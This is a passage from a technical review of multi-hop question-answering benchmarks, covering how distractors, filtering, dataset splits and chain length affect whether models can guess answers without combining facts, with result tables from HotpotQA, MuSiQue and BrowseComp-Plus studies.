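where p is the share of related passages, and a and b measure how much attention the distractors would draw if all of them were unrelated or all were related. Because b is much larger than a, the first related passages take the most attention away from the gold one. Random guessing among competing answers follows a similar curve.

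In a text that long, however, 10% is about a hundred passages, and the models had not been trained on them. Jiang and Bansal's results are closer to what a benchmark builder faces. When they doubled the altered paragraphs per answer paragraph from four to eight, exact-match scores fell from 37.7 to 34.1 for the retrained one-hop model and from 46.9 to 44.3 for the two-hop model that marks supporting sentences.

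## Using many more distractors, from longer contexts to the open web

A benchmark builder who can't find eight distractors that compete with the answer could add hundreds of ordinary ones and hope that some compete. Min and colleagues tested this on single-paragraph BERT, which can't join two hops. They retrieved the paragraphs from Wikipedia by TF-IDF, as HotpotQA's builders had done.

| Paragraphs given to the model | F1 |
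|---|---|
| HotpotQA's usual ten, including both gold paragraphs | 67.1 |
| Ten retrieved from Wikipedia | 38.4 |
| 500 retrieved from Wikipedia | 39.1 |
| 500 retrieved, with both gold paragraphs added | 53.1 |

The score drops 28 points from the first row to the third. Adding the gold paragraphs restores 14 of those points, so half of the loss comes from failed searches. For the bonobo question, the search misses the paragraph on bonobos because the question doesn't mention them. Retrieving 500 paragraphs instead of ten hardly changes the score, probably because the extra paragraphs include some of the missing gold ones but also more wrong answers.

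The remaining 14 points overstate the effect of the extra distractors. For the open setting, Min and colleagues trained the model further on eight tempting paragraphs per question, chosen from 30 retrieved ones. A closer comparison is therefore the model they retrained on similarly selected distractors, which scored 60.1 F1 with eight of them. With about sixty times as many distractors, the open-setting model scored only 7 points lower.

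The formula for random guessing predicts a far bigger effect. With 500 distractors and q = 0.08, the rough estimate for HotpotQA, a guesser should be right 2.5% of the time. One reason the model did so much better is that 34 of the 100 bridge questions in Min and colleagues' sample need only one hop, whatever else the text contains. If the model answered all such questions correctly and kept its average of 58 F1 on comparison questions, it would score about 39 overall. The other 14 points must come mostly from questions that better distractors could have protected from guessing. Paragraphs far down the search results probably compete less often than the first few, and the model can use the question's wording to choose among the paragraphs that do compete.

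The open setting's one advantage is that the first hop helps with the search. For example, a system that has read about the Lomako reserve can look up "bonobo". CogQA, the best open-setting system that Min and colleagues list, scored 48.9 F1, ten points above single-paragraph BERT. In the distractor setting, the best system beat single-paragraph BERT by less than three points.

### More answer options

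Chen and Durrett added more random entities to the original ten options per question in their multiple-choice version of HotpotQA. All their models lost accuracy, but the model that never saw the text still did about as well as the two that read it. The extra options made the task harder without making the text more useful. If one random entity in ten has the right type, going from 10 options to 50 adds only four plausible ones.

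### What a falling score can mean

A model's score can fall for several reasons as the text grows. The model may make fewer lucky guesses because more spans fit the question. A search may miss evidence the model needs, or the model may have all the evidence but use it less well among so much other text. These last two problems also lower the scores of models that reason, so only the drop in lucky guesses makes a benchmark less guessable.

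A single score can't separate these causes, but some comparisons can.

| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Retrieved text with and without the gold paragraphs added | The loss from missed evidence |
| Short and long texts, both without the evidence for one hop | The loss of lucky guesses, at most |
| Short text and the same text with neutral filler added | The effect of length |
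| Neutral filler and real documents, at equal length | The effect of the documents' content |

The second comparison gives only an upper limit because extra text can distract a limited model too. If a model with all the evidence loses more points than the limited model, distraction probably explains the extra loss.

Researchers disagree about how much length matters by itself. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), the performance of five models on mathematics, question answering and coding fell by 13.9% to 85% as the input grew, even though the models could retrieve everything relevant. Performance still fell when the researchers replaced the irrelevant text with whitespace, and when they masked it so that the models could not attend to it.

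Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, argues that masking is an unfair control. Liu hid one statement, such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", in a long text and asked small models for the code. With 32,000 tokens of visible filler (random words, random numbers or a repeated sentence), a 1.5-billion-parameter model was right at least 96% of the time. When Liu masked the same filler, the model was right only about half the time. Masking leaves a long gap in the text's position numbers, and such gaps are absent from models' training.

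Whitespace is also a poor control for length. On MMLU, a multi-subject exam, adding 4,096 tokens of whitespace lowered the same model's score from 59.1% to 36.0%, while the same amount of neutral text lowered it only to 57.5%. Benchmark builders should therefore use visible, neutral text to measure the effect of length.

Liu also filled the text with statements in the same form as the evidence, which reduced accuracy to between 11% and 21% in texts of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Most of the drop came from statements that gave the river a different code, which a benchmark can't use because they contradict the evidence. Statements giving codes for other things reduced accuracy only slightly, at least in texts of up to 2,048 tokens, where Liu could test them separately. They might reduce it more in a multi-hop question, where the reader has to work out that the question is about the river before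 it can dismiss them.

### Padding multi-hop questions with other documents

Gao and colleagues varied both the length of a text and the share of related passages in it. Every text included the gold passage. They found the related passages through a word-based search using the question, and removed any that contained the answer. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, on 200 HotpotQA questions at three text lengths.

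| Text around the gold passage | 4,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One repeated piece of filler | 86.5 | 80.0 | 70.0 |
| Random Wikipedia passages | 80.0 | 60.5 | 49.0 |
| Related passages | 67.0 | 58.0 | 48.0 |

The filler contains no competing answers, so the 16.5-point drop in the first row comes from length. By contrast, length had almost no effect when Liu's models looked up one fact. In the shortest texts, related passages lowered scores much more than random ones. By 32,000 tokens the difference was within the margin of error for 200 questions, and by 128,000 it had almost disappeared.

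On the three single-hop datasets in the same study, related passages still lowered this model's score by 16 to 20 points more than random ones did at 128,000 tokens. HotpotQA may differ because its questions don't name the bridge entity. A model could mistake a random passage about another animal's former name for the one about the bonobo, whereas a single-hop question would name the bonobo and rule that passage out.

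The lower scores could come from lost shortcut guesses or from distraction, and Gao and colleagues did not test a limited model, which would have separated the two. Their filtering experiments point to distraction as the main cause in the longest texts. They started with about 131,000 tokens and gradually removed either the related passages or the random ones. Accuracy rose by nearly the same amount either way until about 47,000 tokens were left. If lost guesses were the main cause, removing related passages should have helped more, because they are more likely to contain competing answers. This suggests that adding more documents to an already long text mostly makes it harder to read.

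*MUDDLE* (2026) compares related and unrelated documents more cleanly. Its unrelated distractors are the hard distractors of other questions, so both groups come from the same sources. They are also about equally long, with medians of 84 and 86 pages for two distractors. A difference in accuracy therefore comes mainly from how closely the documents match the question's topic. The design would suit a multi-hop benchmark if the builder also tested each version with one hop's evidence missing.

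### Search benchmarks with a fixed set of documents

BrowseComp has 1,266 questions, each of which describes its target through several clues. The answers are hard to find on the web but easy to check. Because the live web keeps changing, *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) provides a fixed collection of 100,195 documents for 830 of the questions. The average question has about six evidence documents and 76 hard negatives, which are search results that look relevant but don't support the answer.

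The team found the negatives by having GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler queries, then searching Google for each one. Separate searches are more likely than HotpotQA's single search to find distractors for every clue.

GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% of the questions correctly when given all the evidence and nothing else. When it had to search with a modern search tool, it retrieved 36.9% of the evidence and answered 35.4% of the questions correctly. Those figures fell to 16.4% and 14.6% with BM25, a word-matching method. Missed evidence probably explains most of its failures, but searching also exposed it to distractors. Giving the model the evidence and the hard negatives together would show how much the distractors lower its accuracy.

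Chen and colleagues then added ordinary web pages until the collection held 9.77 million documents, about 98 times as many as before. The accuracy of Qwen3-32B, an open model, fell from 10.4% to 7.1% with the modern search tool. With BM25 it rose from 3.5% to 5.4%, probably because the larger collection gave BM25 a better estimate of which words are rare. These changes are small for a nearly hundredfold increase in documents, but accuracy that starts near 10% can't fall much further.

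In *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), six models searched the BrowseComp-Plus collection after researchers had removed every document that supported the answer. On average, the models answered 6.2% of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts, compared with 26.1% without any search tool. The failed searches apparently distracted them from answers they could otherwise have given.

The 6.2% would understate how guessable the questions are, since the same models could answer four times as many from memory or by guessing. A builder should therefore test models both with no documents and with only distractors. To detect an agent that skips part of the chain, the builder still has to remove the documents for one clue at a time.

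A model can skip some clues even when the documents are complete. In *CMASS*, Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues (2026) checked which facts were needed in 80 BrowseComp-Plus questions. About 30% of the facts were redundant conditions, like the description of Kaiser Ventures' founder, and only confirmed an answer that the other facts already determined.

Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues also tested the 80 questions and 204 HotpotQA bridge questions on a collection of 553 million documents that was not assembled for these questions. The table shows accuracy in percent.

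| Model | HotpotQA, with search | HotpotQA, no documents | BrowseComp-Plus, with search | BrowseComp-Plus, no documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94.6 | 89.7 | 85.0 | 52.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 65.7 | 36.8 | 27.5 | 16.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 70.1 | 27.5 | 16.3 | 5.0 |

GPT-6.1 Sol answers nine in ten of the HotpotQA questions without reading anything, so adding documents can hardly make them a test of reading. Across these questions and two further sets, it got 34 wrong with search, but answered 32 of those correctly when the researchers gave it the evidence directly. Its failures therefore came mostly from not finding the evidence or from trouble using what it had found in a search, not from an inability to combine the facts.

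Adding more documents doesn't stop models from answering from memory, so *LiveBrowseComp* uses 335 new questions that each depend on a fact published in the previous 90 days. All the models scored below 2% without search. With search, they scored between 14 and 36 points lower than on BrowseComp. People solved about the same share of both sets, 31% and 30%, so the new questions don't seem to be harder.

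### Filtering questions used to train search agents

Developers also generate multi-hop questions to train models that search or read long texts, and guessable questions harm this training too. *MAVEN* (Gao and Marttinen, 2026), a paper on evidence-state rewards, uses model-written distractors and filters out questions that one piece of evidence nearly answers.

Their filter uses a small language model to measure how much a set of evidence E helps to predict the correct answer. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, the value of the evidence is

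V(E) = (L(no evidence) − L(E)) / L(no evidence),

where L is the model's average loss on the words of the correct answer. The loss is lower when the model finds those words more probable. The filter discards a question if any single piece of evidence has more than 0.8 times the value of all the evidence together.

Suppose the loss for "pygmy chimpanzee" is 2.0 with no evidence, 0.6 with the bonobo paragraph and 0.4 with both gold paragraphs. The bonobo paragraph then has a value of 0.7, and the full evidence has a value of 0.8. Since 0.7 is more than 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, the filter discards the question.

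The filter tests each piece of evidence without distractors, so it may discard questions that good distractors would have protected from shortcut guessing. It can also miss shortcuts in longer chains. A reader that starts at the third hop of a four-hop question needs two pieces of evidence, which may not have high values individually. Testing the full evidence with one piece removed at a time would catch such cases.

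Gao and Marttinen then padded the remaining questions to between 8,000 and 64,000 tokens with random documents and the model-written distractors. Models trained with their rewards did better on three long-text benchmarks than models trained on the same data with simpler rewards. Their ablations vary the rewards, the reward weights and the small model that measures the evidence, but not the filter or the distractors, so it is unclear from the gains whether either of these prevented guessing.

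Other developers filter by difficulty. *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes removing every question that QwQ-32B could solve with standard search tools. This also removes questions that the model solved by following the whole chain. Like HotpotQA's removal of easy questions, it may also keep guessable ones.

Rewording the question can block shortcuts in the search. *Iris* (2026) replaces every named entity except the answer with a description, so an agent can't start by searching for a name partway along the chain. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes each intermediate entity only by its relation to the previous one, which forces the agent to identify them in order.

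*Bathys* (2026) combines three or four clues that each leave several candidate answers. For example, each clue might lead to a different actor, and the answer is the one film in which they all appear. Answering requires every clue only if no smaller set of them identifies the film, so a builder has to check combinations of clues as well as single ones.

*Demystifying deep search* (2025) takes the opposite approach and removes the clues. One question asks who Kane Cornes's father is. The agent has to find his brother Chad, then Chad's stepmother, and then her husband. The wording gives no help with the later hops. However, the question needs multiple hops only in a controlled collection, because on the open web a single page naming the father would answer it.

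## Composing questions so that every hop is needed

Trivedi and colleagues built MuSiQue by joining existing single-hop questions into longer ones. They therefore knew every sub-question, bridge entity and gold paragraph in advance, and could test each link before anyone wrote the multi-hop question. Repairing a finished dataset is more limited, because adding distractors cannot fix a question with a redundant condition, and filtering can only discard questions that people have already written.

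### The condition a question has to meet

One of MuSiQue's questions is "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" Its sub-questions are "Who was the first President of Namibia?" (Sam Nujoma) and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" (Hifikepunye Pohamba). The question needs both hops only if a reader can't answer "Who succeeded ___?" with the name blanked out. If the supplied text mentions only one successor, the reader can answer it without knowing who the first president was.

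To state this generally, let q_i be a sub-question, a_i its answer and C the supplied paragraphs. M(q; C) is the answer a strong trained model M gives to q after reading C, and ∅ stands for no text. If q_i depends on an earlier sub-question q_j, then q_i^(m_j) is q_i with the mention of a_j masked. A question meets the MuSiQue condition if

- M(q_i^(m_j); C) ≠ a_i for every pair in which q_i depends on q_j, and
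- M(q_i; ∅) ≠ a_i for every sub-question q_i.

The model must fail each dependent sub-question when an earlier answer is masked, and it must fail every sub-question when it has no text to read. Masking tests whether the model can answer a later sub-question without the earlier answer, which happens with probability r in the earlier comparison with p^k. Withholding the text tests whether the model already knows the answer.

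Some sub-questions depend on the answers to two earlier ones. Another MuSiQue question asks when the establishment that "McDonaldization" is named after first opened in the country where Horndean is located. Its last sub-question is "When did the first McDonald's open in England?" The condition masks one earlier answer at a time, which is stricter than masking both together, because the model must fail when either "McDonald's" or "England" is masked, even though it can still see the other.

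A question can meet the condition and still be guessable, because the finished question replaces the blank with a description of the bridge entity, which may hint at the answer. "The first President of Namibia" shows that the answer is connected to the Namibian presidency. A reader who learned from one paragraph that Pohamba was the country's second president could answer without learning about Nujoma. The masked test can miss this shortcut because "Who succeeded ___?" gives no such hint.

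The condition also depends on the choice of M. A model that guesses better or has memorized more facts may correctly answer a question that another model gets wrong.

### From single-hop questions to a finished dataset

The team took its single-hop questions from SQuAD and four other datasets based on English Wikipedia. It dropped a question if none of five trained models got even one word of the answer right, since such a question was probably mislabelled. Without this check, a later filter that keeps the questions models fail would also have kept many faulty ones.

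Two questions could form a pair if they came from different paragraphs, the answer to the first was a named entity that appeared in the second, and the answer to the second did not appear in the first. The same name can refer to different things, so each pair also had to pass three automatic checks that both mentions referred to the same entity. Crowd workers later rejected only 8% of the pairs for mentioning two different entities.

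Trivedi and colleagues then applied their "disconnection filter", using Longformer, a language model designed for long texts. To filter the opening questions, they trained two copies of the model to answer without any text, and dropped a question if the average F1 reached 0.5. To filter the follow-up questions, they masked the bridge entity and supplied the gold paragraph alongside nine distractors. They kept a question if the average F1 was at most 0.25, or at most 0.75 if the models had not consistently identified the gold paragraph. The models were trained on other questions of the same kind, so they could learn to guess.

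The test kept 74.5% of the opening questions but only 26.5% of the follow-up questions. Joining single-hop questions without this test would therefore produce mostly pairs whose second question can be answered without the first. The team simplified one part of the condition and checked only the opening questions to see whether a model could answer them without text.

The team linked the surviving pairs into graphs of six shapes, with two to four hops. Some were simple chains, and others had branches that meet, like the McDonald's question. The team allowed each bridge entity in at most 25 multi-hop questions and each single-hop question in at most 100, and removed any question that formed part of a longer one.

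To split the data, the team repeatedly moved the question with the least overlap into a held-out set. They then discarded every remaining training question that shared a sub-question, answer or gold paragraph with that set.

Each question comes with 20 paragraphs. To find the distractors, Trivedi and colleagues joined the sub-questions into one search query and deleted the intermediate answers. This query keeps the wording of the last sub-question, so it can return paragraphs containing plausible alternatives to the final answer. HotpotQA's search used the finished question, which returned only places for the bonobo example. Trivedi's team also searched only among the gold paragraphs of its single-hop questions. Every distractor therefore contains the answer to some question, and a model can't recognise the gold paragraphs by their general character. The team also never used the same paragraph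 as a distractor in both the training and held-out data, so that a model could not learn to dismiss it.

Seventeen crowd workers, chosen from 100 who took a trial, then wrote a single question from each set of sub-questions and paragraphs. The writing cost about $11,000. They produced 24,814 questions, of which 16,899 have two hops, 5,910 have three and 2,005 have four.

As a check, the team ran the filter again on the validation questions, using models trained on the finished training set. The filter would have kept 79.0% of the follow-up questions and 87.7% of the opening ones. That is far better than the original pool, but about a fifth of the follow-up questions failed a filter they had already passed once.

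### Limited models on three datasets

Trivedi and colleagues tested several limited models on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, using 20,000 training questions from each. Their single-paragraph model selects the paragraph most likely to contain the answer, then reads only that one. The table gives answer F1 scores on the validation sets.

| What the model uses | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
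|---|---|---|---|
| The question without the text | 19.6 | 27.0 | 4.6 |
| The text without the question | 18.4 | 50.1 | 3.4 |
| The question and one paragraph | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
| Disconnected reasoning (DiRe score) | 68.8 | 63.4 | 37.8 |
| Everything (best full model) | 74.9 | 79.8 | 49.8 |

Every limited model did much worse on MuSiQue. The real difference may be larger than the DiRe scores show, because longer chains raise the score and HotpotQA's questions have only two hops.

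On 2WikiMultiHopQA, a model got half the available score even without seeing the question. The same model identified the gold paragraphs with 92.0 F1, compared with 67.6 on HotpotQA and 0.0 on MuSiQue. So on the two older datasets, a model can often tell the gold paragraphs from the distractors without the question. Once it has found them, the question templates of 2WikiMultiHopQA probably leave few likely answers.

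The full models also did worse on MuSiQue, so it may just be harder rather than less guessable. Trivedi and colleagues computed the DiRe scores with a model that selects a few paragraphs and then answers from them. With the complete text, that model scored 74.9 on HotpotQA, 79.5 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 47.3 on MuSiQue. Disconnected reasoning could therefore account for up to 92% of its score on HotpotQA, but for about 80% on each of the other two. By this measure, a 2022 model's score on MuSiQue was no better evidence that it had combined facts than its score on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

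For a benchmark that is meant to last, the score itself matters more than this share. A DiRe score of 37.8 leaves 62 points that the tested guesser could not reach, compared with 31 on HotpotQA. Full models soon gained more of those points. *Single Sequence Prediction over Reasoning Graphs for Multi-hop QA* (2023) describes a model trained to write out the titles of the gold paragraphs and the intermediate answers before the final one. It scored 5 points higher than the best of MuSiQue's original full models, which had scored 52.3 F1 on the test set. The single-paragraph model had scored 35.7 on the same test set, so full models' lead over this guesser grew from about 17 points to about 22, although a newer single-paragraph model might have narrowed it again.

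MuSiQue is also hard for a model unlike the one used to filter it. The filter used Longformer, a transformer, so the team also tested HotpotQA's original baseline, an older, non-transformer design. It scored 51.0 on HotpotQA and only 13.6 on MuSiQue. People scored only five to seven points lower on MuSiQue than on the other two datasets, so bad questions alone don't explain the difficulty.

### What each step contributes

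To find out which steps mattered, Trivedi and colleagues rebuilt the dataset several times, leaving out or changing one step each time. The full model is the end-to-end Longformer, which reads all the paragraphs at once. The difference in the last column is calculated from the F1 scores of the single-paragraph model and the full model.

| Version | Text without the question | One paragraph | Full model | Full minus one paragraph |
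|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue as published | 3.4 | 32.0 | 42.3 | 10.3 |
| Distractors from general Wikipedia | 12.4 | 41.7 | 50.3 | 8.6 |
| No disconnection filter | 8.6 | 59.2 | 60.6 | 1.4 |
| Random split | 69.5 | 85.1 | 87.3 | 2.2 |

The careful split had by far the largest effect. With a random split, a model given no question scored 69.5 F1. The 24,814 questions have only 4,132 different answers and reuse the same paragraphs many times, so a model can often match a group of paragraphs to the answer that went with it in training. Joining single-hop questions creates this problem because each one can end up in dozens of multi-hop questions. Without a careful split, the method may produce a dataset that is easier to guess than HotpotQA.

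Even MuSiQue's split leaves some overlap between the training and validation data. *ChainCheck* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) found 196 documents in both, and only 58.9% of the validation questions had no document in common with the training set. *ChainCheck* compared document titles, while MuSiQue compared paragraphs, and one Wikipedia article can supply several paragraphs. A shared article reveals much less than a shared sub-question, but a model could still learn associations from it like the one between the London article and the United Kingdom.

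The disconnection filter lowered the single-paragraph model's score by 27 points and the full model's by 18. Without the filter, access to the other paragraphs raised the score by only 1.4 points, so the dataset of joined questions barely tested whether a model could join facts. With the filter, access to those paragraphs raised the score by 10.3 points.

The two versions in that comparison differ in more than the filter. People had written questions only for the graphs that passed it, so the team used a language model to write the questions for the unfiltered version. The model may have stayed closer to the wording of the sub-questions, which would make word matching easier. Having the same model rewrite the filtered questions would have shown how much of the 27-point difference came from wording. Wording seems unlikely to explain most of it, since nearly three-quarters of the follow-up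 questions had failed the masked test before anyone composed the multi-hop questions.

Changing the source of the distractors made a smaller difference, about 10 points for the single-paragraph model, but it affected a different shortcut: finding the gold paragraphs without seeing the question. The model that wasn't given the question scored 66.4 F1 at this when the distractors came from general Wikipedia, close to its score on HotpotQA. It scored zero when the distractors were gold paragraphs from other questions, probably because it had stopped naming any paragraphs.

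These results apply to models trained on MuSiQue. The split guards against models memorising the training set, so it makes no difference for a language model that never trained on that set, and it does not help with one that has seen the test questions. The filter and the distractors still matter for such models, because they change what a model can guess from the text it is given.

### Ten paragraphs or twenty

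The team also varied the number of paragraphs, which lets us compare the effect of more distractors with that of better ones. The scores are again F1 for answers.

| Source of the distractors | Paragraphs | One paragraph | Full model | Full minus one paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Wikipedia | 10 | 42.5 | 57.2 | 14.7 |
| General Wikipedia | 20 | 41.7 | 50.3 | 8.6 |
| Other questions' gold paragraphs | 10 | 28.0 | 54.1 | 26.1 |
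| Other questions' gold paragraphs | 20 | 32.0 | 42.3 | 10.3 |

With ten paragraphs per question, taking the distractors from other questions' gold paragraphs lowered the single-paragraph model's score by 14.5 points and the full model's by only 3.1. This shows that a dataset can become much less guessable without becoming much harder.

Going from ten paragraphs to twenty had the opposite effect. With gold-paragraph distractors, the full model, which had all the evidence, lost almost 12 points, while the single-paragraph model gained 4. With distractors from general Wikipedia, the full model lost 7 points and the single-paragraph model lost less than 1.

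Trivedi and colleagues conclude that twenty paragraphs make the dataset "more difficult and less cheatable", and that the effect is stronger with gold-paragraph distractors. Their results support the claim about difficulty. The support for "less cheatable" comes from the model that doesn't see the question. With gold-paragraph distractors, its answer score fell from 5.5 to 3.4, and its score for finding the gold paragraphs fell from 34.6 to zero. That is a real improvement, but the model's answer score was already low. The single-paragraph model guessed better, and it scored higher with twenty paragraphs than with ten.

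It is unclear why its score rose. The random-guessing formula predicts a fall, since more distractors should add competing answers. With 2,417 validation questions, sampling error alone would rarely produce a 4-point difference, but training the same model twice can also give different scores. The larger sets may also have helped in training, because the part of the model that selects a paragraph saw twice as many paragraphs per question and may have learned to choose better. In any case, the experiment gives no evidence that the second ten paragraphs made guessing less successful.

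The full model's loss may also be due more to Longformer than to the dataset. Longformer had to read all twenty paragraphs in one pass, and the model that first selected a few scored 5 points higher on the same texts. No ten-paragraph score is available for that second model. Tao and colleagues measured 87.4% accuracy on MuSiQue, which suggests that current language models handle twenty paragraphs easily, so a builder today would probably lose little by using twenty. In these results, though, ten well-chosen paragraphs separated reasoning from guessing by 26 points, compared with 10 points for twenty paragraphs.

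### Unanswerable twins

A second version of the dataset, MuSiQue-Full, adds an unanswerable copy of every question. Each copy is made by picking one of the question's sub-questions at random and removing every paragraph that mentions that sub-question's answer. Other paragraphs from the same search replace them, so both texts have 20 paragraphs. A model has to label each text as sufficient or insufficient, and answer the question when the text is sufficient.

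MuSiQue-Full scores a model on pairs of texts, only one of which contains enough information to answer the question. If the model correctly judges whether each text is sufficient, it gets the F1 score of its answer from the sufficient one; otherwise it gets zero for the pair. The sufficiency transform uses the same principle but needs 15 texts for a four-hop question, while MuSiQue-Full always needs two.

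| Model (test set) | Answerable questions only | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Question without the text | 4.6 | 0.0 |
| Text without the question | 3.7 | 1.6 |
| One paragraph | 35.7 | 2.3 |
| Best full model | 52.3 | 34.8 |

The single-paragraph model lost nearly all of its score, while the best full model kept two-thirds. This is the widest gap between a limited and a full model in the MuSiQue experiments, but the scoring rule produces part of it. A model that sees only the question must score zero, because it gets identical input for both twins and so gives them the same verdict. A single-paragraph model that guessed sufficiency at random would be right about both twins a quarter of the time, which would give it roughly 9 points. The actual model scored only 2.3, so it must usually have given both twins the same verdict.

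None of these limited models could compare the question with the whole text, and that comparison may be enough to spot a missing hop without reasoning. Han and colleagues removed one hop from MuSiQue questions and gave the results to a simple classifier that used only surface features, such as paragraph length and the number of words shared by the question and paragraphs. It ranked the complete text above the incomplete one in about 92% of pairs, and in about 96% when they removed all the supporting paragraphs.

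Han and colleagues made these incomplete texts themselves, and MuSiQue's own twins may be harder to tell apart because similar paragraphs replace the missing ones. But MuSiQue's rule can remove more than one hop. If the banned answer is Sam Nujoma, the rule removes the paragraph on his presidency, and also the paragraph on his successor if it mentions him. The text then lacks both hops, so even a reader that only looks for the last one may detect that the text is incomplete.

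A builder should therefore add a limited model that uses word overlap to judge whether a text is sufficient and answers from one paragraph. If the overlap test judged both texts correctly in 60% of pairs, combining it with the single-paragraph model's score of 35.7 would give about 21 points. This is nine times the published figure and much closer to the full model's 34.8.

One alternative is to keep all the paragraphs and replace the bridge entity in the later one with a different name, so that the two hops no longer connect. The surface classifier was close to chance on these texts, at 57%. But the edit can still be detected without connecting the passages. On HotpotQA, Han and colleagues measured how probable a language model found each passage, ignoring the connection between passages, and this measure separated the original texts from the edited ones almost perfectly (99.7%). They recommend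 adding a control text in which the name changes in both paragraphs. The chain still holds in this text, so a model that rejects it is reacting to the edit.

For language models that haven't trained on the task, a pair score also depends on how readily they decline to answer. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested 39 models on pairs of sufficient and insufficient texts. On the multi-hop pairs, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B answered 41% of the questions with insufficient text when it replied directly, and 79% when it reasoned first. The share of pairs it got completely right fell from 47.0% to 16.6%. The model probably filled the gap from memory or with a guess instead of declining, since longer reasoning is unlikely to have made it that much worse at following a chain. A tester who uses such pairs on these models should report how often they answer without enough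 text, separately from the pair score.

Zhang and colleagues also trained models on answerable and unanswerable examples. When the two came from different sources, models learned to recognise the source instead of using the text to judge whether the question was answerable. MuSiQue-Full avoids the most obvious version of this problem because it pairs answerable and unanswerable examples that share the same question and draw on the same pool of paragraphs.

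### What newer models can still skip

The part of the condition about answering without text is now the least well met. In 2022, a model trained on MuSiQue's questions alone scored 4.6 F1. On 1,000 of the questions, *Hi-Q* reports 21.7 F1 for GPT-4o-mini and 37.6 for GPT-5, also without text. GPT-5's score from memory is therefore higher than that of the 2022 single-paragraph model and close to the DiRe score. When *Hi-Q* used GPT-5 to rewrite sub-questions during a search, the model also often supplied bridge entities that the search had not found.

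The filter could not have prevented this, because it tested only the opening questions for recall and used Longformer, which can recall far fewer facts than GPT-5. The single-hop questions also come from public datasets about Wikipedia, which current models were very likely trained on. Repeating the no-text test with a current model would remove many of these questions, but the builder would have to do it again for each new generation of models.

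The masked test seems to have worked better, though the evidence is thin. *Making Long-Context Language Models Better Multi-Hop Reasoners* (2024) reports that one annotator with a master's degree in computer science checked 100 examples from a dataset derived from MuSiQue and found nine questions that could be answered by matching keywords. Min and colleagues had found that 69 of 100 HotpotQA bridge questions needed only one hop, but they counted every kind of shortcut, not just keyword matching, so the real difference is probably smaller than the gap between 9 and 69.

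The same annotator checked the reasoning given with each correct answer and found that it left out an essential step in about 15 of the 100 cases. Some of those steps may have been too obvious to write down, and others may be hops that the model skipped, but we can't tell which from the written reasoning.

One drawback of reusing single-hop questions is that a paragraph good enough for the original question may not state the fact the new chain needs. Mo, Mo and Zhu (2026), in *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering*, ran a search system on MuSiQue and had GPT-4.1-mini judge whether the retrieved text answered each sub-question. For 27.3% of the hops, the system retrieved the gold paragraph but GPT-4.1-mini did not find the fact in the retrieved text.

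This figure is probably too high. When the judge and a human disagreed, the judge had usually missed a fact, and a stricter way of counting retrieved paragraphs gives 598 of about 6,400 hops, or 9%. The corresponding figure for HotpotQA bridge questions was 3.1%, perhaps because HotpotQA's workers wrote each question while looking at its two paragraphs, whereas some of MuSiQue's source datasets were built by automatically matching database facts to text. The paragraphs for the question about Mark Shand's wife never mention the marriage, which seems to be a result of this automatic matching. The benchmark still counts a correct answer to such a question as multi-hop reasoning.

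## Lengthening the reasoning chain

One of MuSiQue's four-hop questions asks when Napoleon occupied a certain city. It describes the city only as the place where a woman's mother died, and the woman only as the person who brought Louis XVI style to the court. The intended chain leads from Marie Antoinette to her mother, Maria Theresa, then to Vienna, and finally to 1805. But if the supplied text mentions only one city that Napoleon occupied, a reader can find the year without identifying either woman, so the three extra hops don't prevent guessing.

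### Scores by number of hops on MuSiQue

Trivedi and colleagues report F1 by number of hops for two of their models. One splits the question into sub-questions and answers them in order, using each answer in the next sub-question. The other, the end-to-end Longformer, reads everything at once.

| Hops | Training questions | Validation questions | Step-by-step model | End-to-end model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
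| 2 | 14,376 | 1,252 | 57.9 | about 42 |
| 3 | 4,387 | 760 | 47.9 | about 42 |
| 4 | 1,175 | 405 | 28.1 | about 42 |

The step-by-step model's scores fall roughly as expected for a model that does every hop. If it got each hop right 76% of the time, it would score 58 at two hops, 44 at three and 33 at four. Some of its errors come from splitting the question badly, since it averaged 9.4 points more when given the correct sub-questions.

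The end-to-end model's scores stay flat as the chain gets longer, as they would if it were guessing from the last hop, because earlier hops don't affect such a guess. It was 16 points behind the step-by-step model at two hops but 14 points ahead at four. A developer who looked only at four-hop scores would therefore choose the end-to-end model, even though it may not be following the chain.

Flat accuracy from two hops to four doesn't prove that the model was guessing, though. The single-paragraph model scored ten points lower on average on the same questions, so some of the end-to-end model's score probably came from combining paragraphs. The end-to-end model may also have started partway along the chain, for example by doing only the last two hops of a four-hop question. That would keep its accuracy flat even if it never guessed from a single hop. The four-hop questions may also have easier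 last hops than the two-hop ones, which would hide a loss of accuracy from the extra hops.

Running the single-paragraph model separately at each length would help settle this. If its score were also flat across lengths, and close to the full model's at four hops, guessing would be the likely explanation. The closest available evidence is the missing-paragraph test, in which a small Qwen model trained on MuSiQue hardly needed the first paragraph on three- and four-hop questions, even when it couldn't recall the first fact.

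### What else changes when a chain gets longer

Questions with more hops usually differ from shorter ones in other ways, and most of these differences lower scores whether or not the model is guessing.

Longer chains are more likely to contain a mistake. Trivedi and colleagues warn that a tolerable share of faulty single-hop questions can produce too many faulty multi-hop ones. If 3% of sub-questions are faulty, 6% of two-hop questions and 11% of four-hop questions contain at least one fault. If scores fall as chains lengthen, faulty questions may be part of the reason.

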